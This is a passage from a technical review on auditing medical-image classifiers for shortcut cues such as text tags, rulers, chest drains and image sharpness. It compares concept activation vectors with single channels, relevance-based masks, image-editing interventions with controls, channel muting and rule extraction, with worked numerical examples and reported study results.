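The table gives average precision for a ResNet-50. In each cell, the first number is for the CAV and the second for the best single channel, which the researchers chose on separate validation images.

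| Cue | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaster | 1.00 / 0.85 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.86 |
| Ruler | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.88 / 0.65 |
| Microscope circle (added) | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.91 / 0.29 | 0.86 / 0.26 | 0.91 / 0.54 |
| Timestamp (added) | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.94 / 0.88 |
| Pacemaker | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 0.77 / 0.95 |
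| Brightness (added) | 1.00 / 0.73 | 1.00 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.90 |

The CAV outperformed the best channel in 23 of the 24 cells. Its advantage was largest for cues that affect many channels slightly. In the fourth convolutional layer of the VGG-16, the CAV for brightness had an average precision of 0.97, while the best channel had 0.04, little better than chance.

The exception in the table is the pacemaker in block 4, where one channel reached 0.95 and the CAV only 0.77. A single channel also beat the CAV for timestamps in the VGG-16's last convolutional layer, with 0.83 against 0.43. Late layers sometimes have a channel that responds to almost nothing except the cue. A CAV for such a layer has hundreds or thousands of weights, and the small errors in them can outweigh the benefit of using more channels. Since the activations are already stored, trying both takes little extra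 work.

Pacemakers were hard to detect from early-layer activations, which probably don't separate them from clips, wires and side markers. The CAV's AUC rose from 0.76 in block 1 to 0.97 in block 3. In the VGG-16, it rose from 0.70 in the fourth convolutional layer to 0.98 in the tenth.

Timestamps were easier to detect, with an average precision of 0.87 already in block 1. These CAVs used the maximum of each map, while the probes of Boland and colleagues used the mean, which dilutes small cues. This difference can explain why the added squares in their experiments appeared late.

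Some of the figures rest on very few images. The test set was a tenth of ISIC2019, so by the counts above it would contain about 18 plasters and 26 rulers. The missed annotations also distort the results, because a ruler that is correctly found but unlabelled counts as a mistake. The true average precision for rulers is probably a bit higher than the table shows.

### From a score to a mask

For a localised cue, the auditor may also want to know which pixels it covers, for instance to paint over it later. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can provide this if it starts from the cue's score instead of the diagnosis. The starting relevance is the elementwise product of the activations and the CAV:

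$$R(x) = a(x) \circ h, \qquad R_k = a_k(x)\,h_k$$

For the tagged image in the invented example, this gives 1.80 for the letter channel, −0.15 for the metal channel and −0.10 for the bone channel, which add up to the score of 1.55. LRP then passes these amounts back through the earlier layers to the pixels. The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the image made it score highly for the cue. Because the class score isn't used in the calculation, the heatmap doesn't show what the network used for its diagnosis.

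To turn the heatmap into a mask, the researchers used Otsu's method. It tries every possible threshold $t$ and keeps the one that best separates the pixels into a low and a high group, by maximising

$$\sigma^2(t) = w_0\, w_1\,(\mu_0 - \mu_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of pixels in the two groups and $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ their mean relevances. The method will split almost any heatmap, including that of an image without the cue, so it is only worth applying to images that someone has checked.

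The researchers had added the timestamps and microscope circles themselves and knew exactly where they were. They measured how much of the relevance fell inside the true area, and the intersection over union (IoU) between the true area and the computed mask. For the ResNet-50 the results were:

| Layer | Timestamp, relevance inside | Timestamp, IoU | Microscope, relevance inside | Microscope, IoU |
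|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Block 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| Block 3 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Block 4 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Timestamps were easiest to locate from the middle layers. This is plausible because locating them requires both distinguishing digits from other bright edges and a reasonably fine grid. The best layer for finding images with a cue is not always the best for locating the cue within them. In the VGG-16, the fourth convolutional layer ranked timestamped images best, with an average precision of 0.85, but its masks had an IoU of only 0.26, compared with 0.60 for masks from the tenth layer.

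The microscope results look poor because the networks responded only to the circle's border, not the whole black area. Suppose the black area is everything outside a circle of radius 100 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. A mask that exactly covers a five-pixel-wide rim just outside the circle would have an IoU of only 0.17. The border is a simple edge, which may be why the earliest layers located it best.

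Imperfect masks can still be useful. When the researchers fine-tuned the VGG-16 with a penalty for relying on pixels inside the computed timestamp masks, its accuracy on timestamped test images rose from 67% to 95%, compared with 96% using the exact masks. The imprecision mattered more for the ResNet-50, whose accuracy rose from 62% to 76% with the computed masks and to 82% with the exact ones. A brightness cue has no region to outline, so an auditor has to rely on the score alone.

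### Text recognition and other detectors that ignore the classifier

Software can also find text without using the classifier under audit. *BUSClean* (Bunnell, Hung and colleagues, 2024) presents a program that prepares breast ultrasound images for training. It reads the text on each image with an off-the-shelf text recogniser and sorts it by matching patterns, such as a clock position or a distance from the nipple. To find calipers, it blacks out the outer 15% of the image, applies an edge filter, and looks for shapes between 10 and 70 pixels across.

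On 430 test images from the clinics that supplied the development data, sensitivity for different kinds of text ranged from 95.8% to 100%, and specificity from 98.2% to 100%. For calipers, sensitivity was 96.7% and specificity was 93.3%. On 780 images from a hospital in Egypt, sensitivity was 88.6% for text but only 43.3% for calipers. In many of these images a dotted line joined the calipers, so the program treated them as one large shape and rejected it.

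Bunnell and colleagues raised the sensitivity for calipers to 92.1% by adding a line detector. They designed the detector after looking at the failures in those same images, so it could well do worse at another hospital. A text recogniser or an edge filter needs a small labelled test at every new hospital, just as a CAV does.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (Selby, González Solares and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that finds annotations and fills in the area behind them. It removed them completely from 88.5% of the test images. Another 8.9% had none, so the tool fully cleaned about 97% of the images that had annotations. In 0.47% of images, it mistook jewellery or metal on clothing for an annotation and painted over part of the lungs.

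Cues without text need other detectors. *S²COPE* (2026) uses a vision-language model to describe skin images in phrases such as "orange circular marker". Filtering by these descriptions found images containing coloured patches with 95.5% precision and 83.4% sensitivity. The model produced the descriptions without a list of artefacts, but the researchers used patch labels to decide which groups of descriptions to filter on.

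The main weakness of such detectors for an audit is that they also find text the classifier may not use or even encode. Activations, however, can only reveal what the classifier encodes. If it discards the difference between two scanners' fonts, no CAV will recover that difference, although a text recogniser might. The recogniser is therefore safer for simply counting tags, because its mistakes don't depend on what the classifier has learned.

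A recogniser also returns the words themselves. In the clinics' test images, 92.6% had some text, so the presence of text does little to distinguish one image from another. Wording that refers to a biopsy or the armpit could be far more informative. Bunnell and colleagues suggest that sonographers may annotate suspicious scans more often, which would make text a cue to cancer. They can't test this with their own clinic images, because they selected only women whose scans had been negative, benign or probably benign.

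### Counting a rare cue

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when the cue is rare. In a hypothetical collection of 40,000 radiographs, 800 (2%) have a tag. A detector with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity correctly flags 760 of them, but it also flags 5% of the 39,200 untagged images, or 1,960. Only 28% of the 2,720 flagged images have a tag.

Raising the sensitivity to 100% would barely change the share of flagged images that carry a tag, whereas a specificity of 99% would cut the false alarms to 392 and raise that share to 66%. The first detector is still useful because it misses only 40 tags, and checking the 2,720 images it flags takes under four hours at five seconds each, compared with 56 hours for the whole collection.

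If only the number of tags matters, the auditor can estimate it without checking every flag. With a flagged share $f$, the true share is

$$p = \frac{f + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1} = \frac{0.068 + 0.95 - 1}{0.95 + 0.95 - 1} = 0.02$$

The formula is sensitive to errors in the specificity. If the true specificity were 94% and the auditor assumed 95%, she would estimate about 3% instead of 2%.

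### Testing the association with the label

Once the tagged images are known, the auditor can compare their labels with those of the rest. Suppose she has found all 800, and that 560 of them are abnormal, compared with 15,680 of the other 39,200:

| | Abnormal | Normal | Share abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tag | 560 | 240 | 70% |
| Without tag | 15,680 | 23,520 | 40% |

The odds of an abnormality are 560/240 with a tag and 15,680/23,520 without one. The odds ratio is

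$$\frac{560/240}{15{,}680/23{,}520} = 3.5$$

with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.0 to 4.1.

Computing the odds ratio from the unchecked flags would be a mistake, because the detector's errors can bias it in either direction. If the errors are unrelated to the diagnosis, the 1,960 false alarms dilute the flagged group and the odds ratio falls to 1.4. If the CAV has partly learned to recognise disease, its false alarms will be mostly abnormal images, which can inflate the odds ratio. For example, if 40% of images were abnormal both with and without the tag, but 70% of the false alarms were abnormal, the flags would give an odds ratio of about 2.6 even though the tag had no link with the label.

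An odds ratio of 3.5, if real, shows that a network could use the tag as a shortcut. The ratio is calculated only from the images and their labels, so it is the same for every network and can't show whether a particular one uses the tag. *UNMASK* (2026), which deals with text classifiers, makes the same distinction. It defines a data artefact by its association with the label and notes that a trained model may rely on only some of the artefacts in its data.

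In this invented example, a network may gain little from learning the tag. Only 2% of the 40,000 images have a tag, so ranking them by the tag alone gives an AUC of 0.51. In the pooled data of Zech and colleagues, ranking by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network could do well here without using the tag, but one that did use it might misjudge many of the 800 tagged images.

Because the data are pooled across hospitals, the association may come from the hospital rather than the tag. The odds ratio could then be close to 1 within each hospital.

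Comparing the network's predictions for tagged and untagged images also cannot show whether it relies on the tags. Since 70% of the tagged images are abnormal, a network that used only the bones would still predict more abnormalities among them.

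## Testing whether the cue changes the prediction by altering images

An auditor can separate a tag's effect from differences between patients by changing only the tag in an image and comparing the predictions for the two versions. If erasing the tag lowers the predicted probability of an abnormality from 0.90 to 0.60, the bones can't be the cause, because they are the same in both versions.

An auditor can test whether a network uses a cue by giving it altered images, without further training, and checking whether its predictions change. The auditor can also train a new network on altered images and compare its accuracy with the original's. This tests whether a network could do without the cue, but it reveals little about the original network, since the new one has different weights and may have learned different features. For example, a network that relies heavily on tags might fail when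 they are removed, while a network trained without tags might be as accurate as the first one was with them.

The table below lists the usual alterations. The method in the last row doesn't alter the image, but it is often used instead when editing is difficult.

| Test | Question for a trained network | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cover or inpaint the cue | Does the prediction depend on the cue? | The fill can affect the prediction too |
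| Keep only the cue | Is the cue enough by itself? | The image looks like nothing in the training set |
| Insert the cue into clean images | Does the cue create false alarms? | A pasted cue may not look like a real one |
| Swap cues between classes | Does the prediction follow the cue or the anatomy? | Each class needs its own version of the cue |
| Crop the border | Does the frame matter? | Cropping can also change the size of the anatomy |
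| Compare images with and without the cue | Does the network do worse on one group? | The patients differ in other ways |

### Covering the markers in MURA

The feature maps of bone radiographs had raised the suspicion that networks trained on MURA rely on text. In 2021, Paul Yi and colleagues investigated this using MURA's 40,561 radiographs. According to Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, they trained three DenseNet-121 networks to separate normal from abnormal images, one on the original radiographs, one on radiographs with a black box over each marker, and one on the markers alone. A radiologist then inspected heatmaps of 500 test images.

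| Images for training and testing | AUC | Heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | 0.844 | 89% emphasised the markers |
| Markers covered | 0.857 | 91% emphasised the anatomy |
| Markers only | 0.638 | |

The difference between the first two AUCs was statistically significant (p = 0.02).

The 0.638 figure is probably the most informative. Most images in MURA have text, but something about the markers evidently helps to identify the abnormal ones, perhaps because some radiographers or machines see more injured patients. The second network did at least as well without markers, so the task doesn't require them.

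Neither result shows how much the first network relied on the markers, because each network was tested on the same kind of image it was trained on. A direct test would be to run the first network on the covered images and count how many predictions change. Its heatmaps make some reliance plausible, but they probably exaggerate it. A network given only the markers reached an AUC of just 0.638, so the first network almost certainly used something else as well, probably the bones, to reach 0.844.

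It is also unclear why covering the markers raised the AUC. If markers predict abnormalities in both the training and test images, covering them removes useful information, and the AUC should stay the same or fall. The first network may have memorised particular markers that didn't help with new patients. The increase could also be due to chance. The p-value presumably accounts for the choice of test patients, but not for variation from retraining the same network with a different random start. The researchers apparently trained only one network per condition, so a difference of 0.013 could easily come from variation between training runs. Repeating each run a few times would help show whether it did.

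The black boxes hide a marker's letters but preserve its position and rough size. If abnormal images tend to have larger markers, they also tend to have larger boxes, and the second network could have used box size as a cue. To check this, one could train a fourth network on blank images that contain only the boxes. An AUC near 0.5 would rule the boxes out as a cue.

### Removing text, swapping digits and adding calipers

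Selby and colleagues ran the direct test missing from the MURA results. They trained networks to classify the projection of chest radiographs, using original images, images with the text inpainted, or images with black boxes over the text. They tested each network on images with and without text. The network trained on originals lost a significant amount of accuracy and sensitivity when the text was removed, so it had been using the text. The networks trained without text did well on both kinds of image.

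This result is not surprising, because the text on a chest radiograph may state the projection. The design is still a good model for other audits. Besides the edited images, the researchers tested every network on radiographs that had no annotations or whose annotations had been cropped out by hand. Those images contain no traces of inpainting that a network could react to.

Sikaroudi, Hosseini and colleagues (2023) report a more extreme case in *Generalization of vision pre-trained models for histopathology*. They printed the correct answer in the top left corner of small images of lymph-node tissue, using 1 for tumour and 0 for healthy tissue, and trained a DenseNet on them. With ordinary training, the same network correctly classified 96.4% of images from a hospital not represented in its training data. After training with the digits, its accuracy on images without digits was about 50%,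 no better than guessing, since half the images showed tumours.

Sikaroudi and colleagues also swapped the digits. The network classified a tumour image as "tumour" when it carried a 1 and as "healthy" when it carried a 0. Its prediction for a healthy image also matched the digit. The paper shows this for only two images, but the accuracy of 50% suggests that the network had learned almost nothing about the tissue. The digit matched the diagnosis in every training image, which is rare for real tags. In the experiments of Boland and colleagues, a cue's influence fell steeply once that match was imperfect.

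With ultrasound recordings, researchers can test a cue without editing images. Lin and colleagues trained a network to outline organs in 3,775 ultrasound images from late pregnancy, most of which presumably had text and calipers. They first erased the annotations from the test images by inpainting. They then used 110 recordings of examinations in which the sonographer froze the picture before adding the annotations. These recordings contain the same frame with and without calipers, so any difference in the outline must come from the annotations.

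The table gives Dice scores, which measure how well two outlines overlap; 100 is a perfect match. The first two rows compare the network's outline with a doctor's, and the last two compare the network's outlines of the frozen frame before and after annotation.

| | Head | Abdomen | Femur | Cervix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images with annotations | 77.0 | 82.1 | 93.8 | 76.3 |
| Same images, annotations erased | 70.9 | 78.9 | 91.8 | 71.8 |
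| Frozen frame, original network | 89.1 | 94.8 | 91.5 | 82.4 |
| Frozen frame, network retrained on erased images | 98.4 | 98.5 | 95.4 | 97.0 |

Erasing the annotations lowered the scores by 2 to 6 points. Inpainting may account for part of this drop, because it may blur the edge of an organ where a caliper used to be. It can't be the whole explanation, because the outlines also changed in the recordings, where nobody had edited the picture. The retrained network was much more stable. These scores measure only stability, so they don't show which of the two outlines was better.

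Erasing a conspicuous mark can also have little effect. *MedQA-MM* removed arrows, boxes and similar hints from 200 medical images and asked vision-language models the same questions before and after. Accuracy fell by 3.2 to 3.75 percentage points for three of the models. Other models often mentioned the marks in their explanations but lost little accuracy without them. A model's explanation may therefore be as unreliable as a heatmap for judging whether the model relies on a cue.

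### Hiding the anatomy

All these tests require a suspected cue. Without one, an auditor can hide the anatomy and see how well a network still predicts from the rest of the image. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this in *Mask of Truth* with 93,203 chest radiographs from PadChest. They made five versions of the dataset: full images, images without the lungs, images with only the lungs, and two more that used a rectangle around the lungs instead of their exact outline. They trained DenseNet-121 networks on each version and tested every network on all five.

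For all five diagnoses, the networks trained on full images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. When the researchers trained and tested networks without the whole rectangle, the AUC was still at least 0.74 for pneumonia and 0.85 for fluid around the lungs. Simple classifiers given only the patient's birth year, sex and projection scored 0.60 and 0.72, respectively. A radiology resident who looked at images with the lungs hidden found only 2 of the 35 conditions present, one of them an enlarged heart that was still visible.

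Some of this information may be legitimate. Masking the lungs can leave the fluid that collects around them visible, and a mask that follows their exact outline also leaves the heart visible. The rectangular mask hides more of both. Also, a network trained on full images was not trained on chests that are black everywhere except in the lungs, so its poor results on such images may be due to their unfamiliarity. This objection doesn't apply to the networks trained on masked images, so their high AUCs are better evidence that PadChest contains cues outside the lungs.

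Most of those cues seem to be specific to the dataset. On full images from the NIH collection, networks trained on images without the lungs had AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63, compared with 0.56 to 0.72 for networks trained on full images. Part of that difference could be because the first group's training images didn't include lungs.

Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the retina. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on full images had an AUC of 0.68, while those given only the disc reached 0.78. The AUC was 0.58 with the disc removed and 0.44 with a rectangle around it removed. This is roughly what one would expect if the networks relied on the disc.

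A further test casts doubt on that conclusion. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in the images of one class only, the AUC of the disc-only networks rose to 1.0, so these networks were evidently sensitive to the size of that area. Because the mask follows the disc's outline, the visible area normally reveals the disc's size, which is not by itself a sign of glaucoma. The mask had therefore made disc size easier to detect, and hiding everything outside the disc could not expose this shortcut because the cue was the disc itself.

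### Frames, sharpness and COVID-19 radiographs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers used radiographs of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another, so any feature that identified the source also identified the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent networks relied on such confounders and failed when tested in new hospitals. They also warned that good results on outside data do not prove that a network relies on signs of disease.

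Covering the side markers did not solve the problem. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, point out that shortcuts remained even in images reduced to lung tissue. They suspected contrast and sharpness, which vary between machines. Because sharpness can't be masked like a marker, they inserted it as a cue instead. They randomly divided 46,894 chest radiographs without findings into two halves, changed the sharpness of one half, and trained networks to tell the halves apart. The halves differed only in sharpness, so the networks could only learn to use that cue. The researchers did the same for contrast.

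They then applied these detectors to collections of COVID-19 radiographs. In COVIDx, a public collection, the sharpness and contrast detectors separated infected from uninfected patients with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81. In three other collections, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. A COVID-19 network trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on the COVIDx test set but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the other three collections. A network trained on images from the same hospitals in the same months scored 0.78 on its own test set and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere.

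The detectors show that the cue was available in COVIDx, much as an odds ratio does for a text tag, but not that the COVID-19 network used it. The network's collapse in performance on other collections makes that likely. Running the network on blurred or sharpened test images would directly test whether it relies on the cue.

Painting over a black border or frame with the surrounding background tests its effect without moving or resizing anything else in the image. Cropping also removes the border or frame, but it can enlarge the anatomy, as it may have done with the framed finger in MURA.

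Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, define framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings change but the evidence doesn't. Measuring that would require an intervention. The measure they report is the share of the class activation map that lies outside the lungs:

$$B = \frac{E_{\text{out}}}{E_{\text{in}} + E_{\text{out}}}$$

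where $E_{\text{in}}$ and $E_{\text{out}}$ are the sums of the heatmap's values inside and outside the lung mask. Nothing in the image changes, so $B$ describes only where the heatmap is bright. Their training method pushes heatmaps towards the shape of the lungs, which lowers $B$ almost by design. A network with a low $B$ could still react to the frame, because the receptive fields of cells over the lungs can extend to the edge of the image.

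Batchuluun and colleagues count changed predictions after rotating the images, but rotation moves the lungs along with the frame. A direct test of sensitivity to framing would keep the lungs, replace their surroundings with another patient's, and count how many predictions change.

### Comparing patients with and without a chest drain

A chest drain is much harder to erase than a text tag because it crosses the lung, so researchers have mostly compared results for patients with and without drains instead of editing the images. In the usual reference, *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019), a network detected pneumothorax in the NIH images with an AUC of 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with drains and 0.77 for cases without. The cases without drains matter more to doctors, because a patient with a drain is already receiving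 treatment.

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found a similar gap with a network trained on CheXpert, and the gap was wider on images from a different hospital. The AUC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without them on CheXpert images, compared with 0.81 and 0.66 on NIH images. Doctors at both hospitals treat pneumothorax with drains, so a network can use the same shortcut at both. Someone who looked only at the AUC for patients with drains would conclude that the network had transferred quite well, which is the danger DeGrave and colleagues described.

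These gaps don't prove that the network used the drains. Patients who receive a drain often have a larger pneumothorax, which is easier to see, though the drain then shrinks it. The gaps also depend on the choice of negative images. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues used the same 300 negative images in every test, and none of them had a drain. In the test where every positive image had a drain, a network that detected only drains would therefore have had a perfect score.

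Looking at drains in healthy patients helps separate the explanations. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the predicted probability of pneumothorax was higher with a drain, both in patients who had the disease and in patients who didn't. A visible pneumothorax can't explain the difference in patients without the disease. But this still compares different people, and some of the healthy patients with drains may have only just recovered. The gap also isn't large for every network, and was only 0.028 for the MedCLIP probes of Pedersen and colleagues.

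Inserting drains into healthy radiographs would be more conclusive. *RoentMod* describes a generative model that adds a chosen finding to a real chest radiograph, and compares a classifier's predictions before and after the change. Adding one finding also raised the predicted probability of others. A similar model might be able to add realistic drains, but someone would have to check that it doesn't also add signs of pneumothorax.

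### A two-by-two test

A single number for the cue's effect is hard to judge without knowing how much the disease itself matters to the network. Changing both gives a comparison. Suppose an auditor has 100 radiographs that each contain a lesion and a text tag. She makes three more versions of each, one without the tag, one without the lesion and one without either, and gives all four to the network. These are the invented mean predictions:

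| | With tag | Without tag | Effect of tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| With lesion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Without lesion | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| Effect of lesion | 0.35 | 0.45 | |

The average effect of the tag is

$$\frac{(0.90 - 0.60) + (0.55 - 0.15)}{2} = 0.35$$

and the average effect of the lesion is

$$\frac{(0.90 - 0.55) + (0.60 - 0.15)}{2} = 0.40$$

The network has learned to recognise the lesion, but the tag affects its prediction almost as much. With a threshold of 0.50, the network will wrongly classify many healthy images with a tag as abnormal.

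The tag seems to matter less when there is a lesion (a rise of 0.30 against 0.40), mostly because a prediction that is already high has little room to rise. Log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, have no upper limit, and on that scale the tag adds 1.79 with the lesion and 1.94 without it. These values are close enough to suggest that the network roughly adds the evidence from the tag to that from the lesion. With real data, it is better to convert each image's prediction to log-odds before averaging.

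Erasing a lesion convincingly is difficult. A simpler design is to use real images of healthy patients for the bottom row and paste tags into them. The tag's effect is still measured by comparing images of the same patient, but the lesion's effect is now measured by comparing different patients.

### Controls for the edit

Covering a tag also adds a patch to the image, so the best control is to add the same patch where there is no tag. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, used this control to test whether models stop reporting a lesion once it is erased. For each of 219 images, they erased the lesion with an inpainting tool, then used the same tool to fill an area of the same shape elsewhere. They counted how often a model stopped reporting the lesion after the first edit and subtracted how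 often it did so after the second, so a model that reacts the same way to both edits scores zero.

The same subtraction works for tags. Suppose the mean prediction is 0.90 on the original images, 0.60 with the tag covered, and 0.86 with an identical patch elsewhere. Then adding a patch accounts for 0.04 of the fall, and the tag accounts for the other 0.26. The control patch should cover something comparable, such as an empty corner with the same brightness as the background behind the tag. If it covers part of a fracture, the prediction will fall because the patch hides evidence of the fracture.

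The choice of fill also matters because a black box can replace one strong edge with another. Beside tissue, the box's border produces an activation of 1.20 in the vertical-edge filter from the first section, the same as zero padding, compared with 2.55 for a white letter. On the dark background, which has a brightness of 0.10, the box produces only 0.30. An auditor can repeat the test with a black box, a patch of the local average brightness and an inpainted patch. If all three change the predictions by about the same amount, the fill is probably not responsible for the change.

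Inpainting has its own risks because the tool fills the gap with content that its training makes likely there. In a study of everyday scenes, *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) addresses this by recreating all the edited images with a second tool of a different type, and the main findings held. The paper also warns that a generative tool may change parts of the image outside the selected area. MedQA-MM limits this by pasting only the edited patch back into the original. A simple check is to subtract the edited image from the original, since every pixel outside the patch should be zero.

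Someone also has to confirm that the cue is gone. Gurram and colleagues showed two specialists 36 images from which a lesion had been erased, without telling them about the editing, and the specialists still saw the lesion in 16. Some of these may have been errors, because one of the specialists, a radiologist, also reported findings in 5 of 29 images that never had a lesion. Text is easier to check, because a text recogniser can go through thousands of edited images and flag any that still have readable letters.

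The statistics should make use of the pairing. Imagine 100 images whose predictions have a standard deviation of 0.25, both before and after the edit, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two. If the auditor treats them as two unrelated groups, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25^2 + 0.25^2}{100}} \approx 0.035$$

If she computes the difference for each image first, it is

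$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.25^2 \times (1 - 0.9)}{100}} \approx 0.011$$

An average change of 0.05 is easy to miss in the first analysis but obvious in the second. When several images come from one patient, she should treat the patient as the unit of analysis, for example by drawing random samples of patients to compute the confidence interval.

She should also count the predictions that switch from normal to abnormal, or the reverse, because this catches effects that the average change or the AUC can miss. An "L" might raise some predictions while an "R" lowers others, leaving the average change near zero. If every image has a tag and each tag adds the same amount to the score, covering them all leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged, even though many patients' scores may cross the threshold for a diagnosis.

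A network retrained on the edited images can also learn to use the edit itself as a cue. If 70% of tagged images are abnormal and the auditor covers every tag with a black box, 70% of the boxed images are abnormal too, so the box predicts the diagnosis as well as the tag did. Adding boxes to untagged images, in the same positions and equally often in both classes, removes most of this correlation. Inpainting leaves fainter traces than boxes, but a network may still detect them.

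Results on edited images can be misleading. Gurram and colleagues trained a small model on images with erased lesions, and it then reported the lesion in only 9.6% of test images with the lesion erased, compared with 41.1% to 61.6% for nine commercial models. But on 103 pairs of unedited colonoscopy frames, one with a polyp and one without, training had not made it better at telling the two apart. A network retrained on images with erased tags therefore needs testing on images that never had a tag.

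## Switching off the channels that carry the cue

Image editing works poorly for chest drains and is even harder for scanner noise. An auditor can instead change the activations inside the network. She picks the channels that seem to respond to the cue, sets their feature maps to zero, and lets the later layers compute a prediction. If predictions change for images with the cue but not for images without it, the network was probably using the cue through those channels.

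She needs both groups of images because a channel that responds to text may also respond to metal screws, and muting it would then remove evidence the network should use.

### Muting and projection

Muting a channel in the last layer of a network like DenseNet-169 lowers the score by the channel's weight times its average activation. In the first section's example, muting the text channel removes 0.10 and muting the lung channel removes 0.60. In earlier layers, no single weight determines the effect, so the auditor has to run the network with the channel muted to measure it.

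Replacing a channel's map with the channel's average over images without the cue is usually safer than setting it to zero. If that average is 1.0, for example, a map of zeros gives the later layers an input they may never have received in training.

Overall accuracy is too coarse a measure for this test. If 2% of images have a tag, accuracy can fall by at most two percentage points, even if the prediction for every tagged image flips. It is better to compare predictions image by image, separately for tagged and untagged images.

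A cue such as brightness affects many channels slightly, and muting them all would cripple the network. Projection removes only the cue's direction. With $a$ as the list of activations, $h$ as the concept activation vector (CAV) for the cue, and $m$ as the average of $h^\top a$ over images without the cue, the new activations are

$$a' = a - \lambda h, \qquad \lambda = \frac{h^\top a - m}{h^\top h}$$

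Afterwards every image has the same cue score, $m$.

In an invented example, the last layer has a letter, a metal and a bone channel, each summarised by its average. A tag raises the letter channel and, to a lesser extent, the metal channel, so $h = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$. Clean images average (0.5, 0.5, 1.0), which gives $m = 0.7$. The class score for an abnormality weights the channels by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3.

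| | Letter | Metal | Bone | Class score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image with a tag | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.03 |
| The same, after projection | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Image with screws, no tag | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.75 |
| The same, after projection | −0.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.79 |

Projection works as intended on the tagged image. It returns the activations to the clean average, and the score falls by 1.28, which is the amount the tag contributed. But the score for the image with screws also falls, by 0.96, even though that image has no tag, and ends up barely above the clean average of 0.75. Projection also makes that image's letter activation negative, which is impossible after a ReLU.

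Projection can also remove too little, because the network may encode the cue along several directions and removing one leaves the others. The auditor can check this by training a new linear probe on the projected activations. If the probe can still detect the tag, an unchanged prediction is only weak evidence that the network ignores it.

### Comparing with random channels

If muting ten suspected channels changes nothing, the network may be ignoring the cue, or it may still use the cue but tolerate the muting. In *Extracting Meaningful High-Fidelity Knowledge from Convolutional Neural Networks*, Ngan, Garcez and Townsend (2022) muted random channels in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 networks trained to detect either pleural effusion or COVID-19. They increased the share of muted channels in steps of 10%, with 20 repeated runs, and accuracy held up until 60 to 70% of the channels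 were off.

A change in the predictions also needs a comparison, because muting any ten channels may shift them a little. The auditor should mute many random sets of the same size, for example 99. If the suspected channels mattered no more than random ones, muting them would change the predictions for tagged images more than every one of the 99 random sets only about 1 time in 100. The random channels should be about as active as the suspected ones, since many deep feature maps are blank and muting a blank map changes nothing.

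A random comparison can't make a null result informative, though, as the COVID-19 networks of Ngan and colleagues show. As in many early COVID-19 datasets, the healthy and infected radiographs came from different collections. One channel had high values for sharp, high-contrast images and low values for greyer ones, and it separated healthy from infected patients well. The researchers considered this difference a shortcut, and it had remained after manual screening of the images and a contrast correction applied to all of them.

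The greyness channel belonged to a large group that the researchers could not match to any part of the chest. When they muted the whole group, accuracy barely changed. Perhaps the networks hardly needed greyness, since the lungs also differed between the two classes. Or the later layers could have used greyness information from the remaining channels, which probably encoded it too because greyness affects an entire image. Muting can't distinguish these explanations, but evening out the greyness in the images could, because that removes the cue from every channel.

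Muting a group of channels is also a different test from keeping only that group. In the effusion networks, muting either the channels for the mediastinum or those for the angle between heart and diaphragm reduced accuracy only slightly, but muting both reduced it to chance. Each group could compensate for the loss of the other, so muting them only one at a time would have made both look unimportant.

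### Turning channels into rules

Muting shows how much a group of channels matters, but not how the network combines them. ERIC (Extracting Relations Inferred from Convolutions) approximates the combination with a few readable rules. For image $i$ and channel $k$, it adds up the absolute activations in the feature map and compares the sum with the channel's average over all $N$ training images:

$$n_{i,k} = \sum_{x,y} |A_{i,k}(x,y)|, \qquad \theta_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} n_{i,k}$$

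The channel counts as true for that image if $n_{i,k}$ exceeds $\theta_k$ and as false otherwise. A decision tree then learns to predict the network's output, rather than the patient's diagnosis, from these values. The tree's fidelity is the share of images on which it agrees with the network.

In 2024, Ngan and colleagues applied ERIC to the effusion network whose channels they had matched to anatomy. A clinician rejected the two collarbone channels in the first tree and a third channel with no clear location, and the researchers replaced them with channels for the left and right hila. One rule in the final tree predicts a healthy chest when the upper mediastinum channel is true and the heart outline channel is false.

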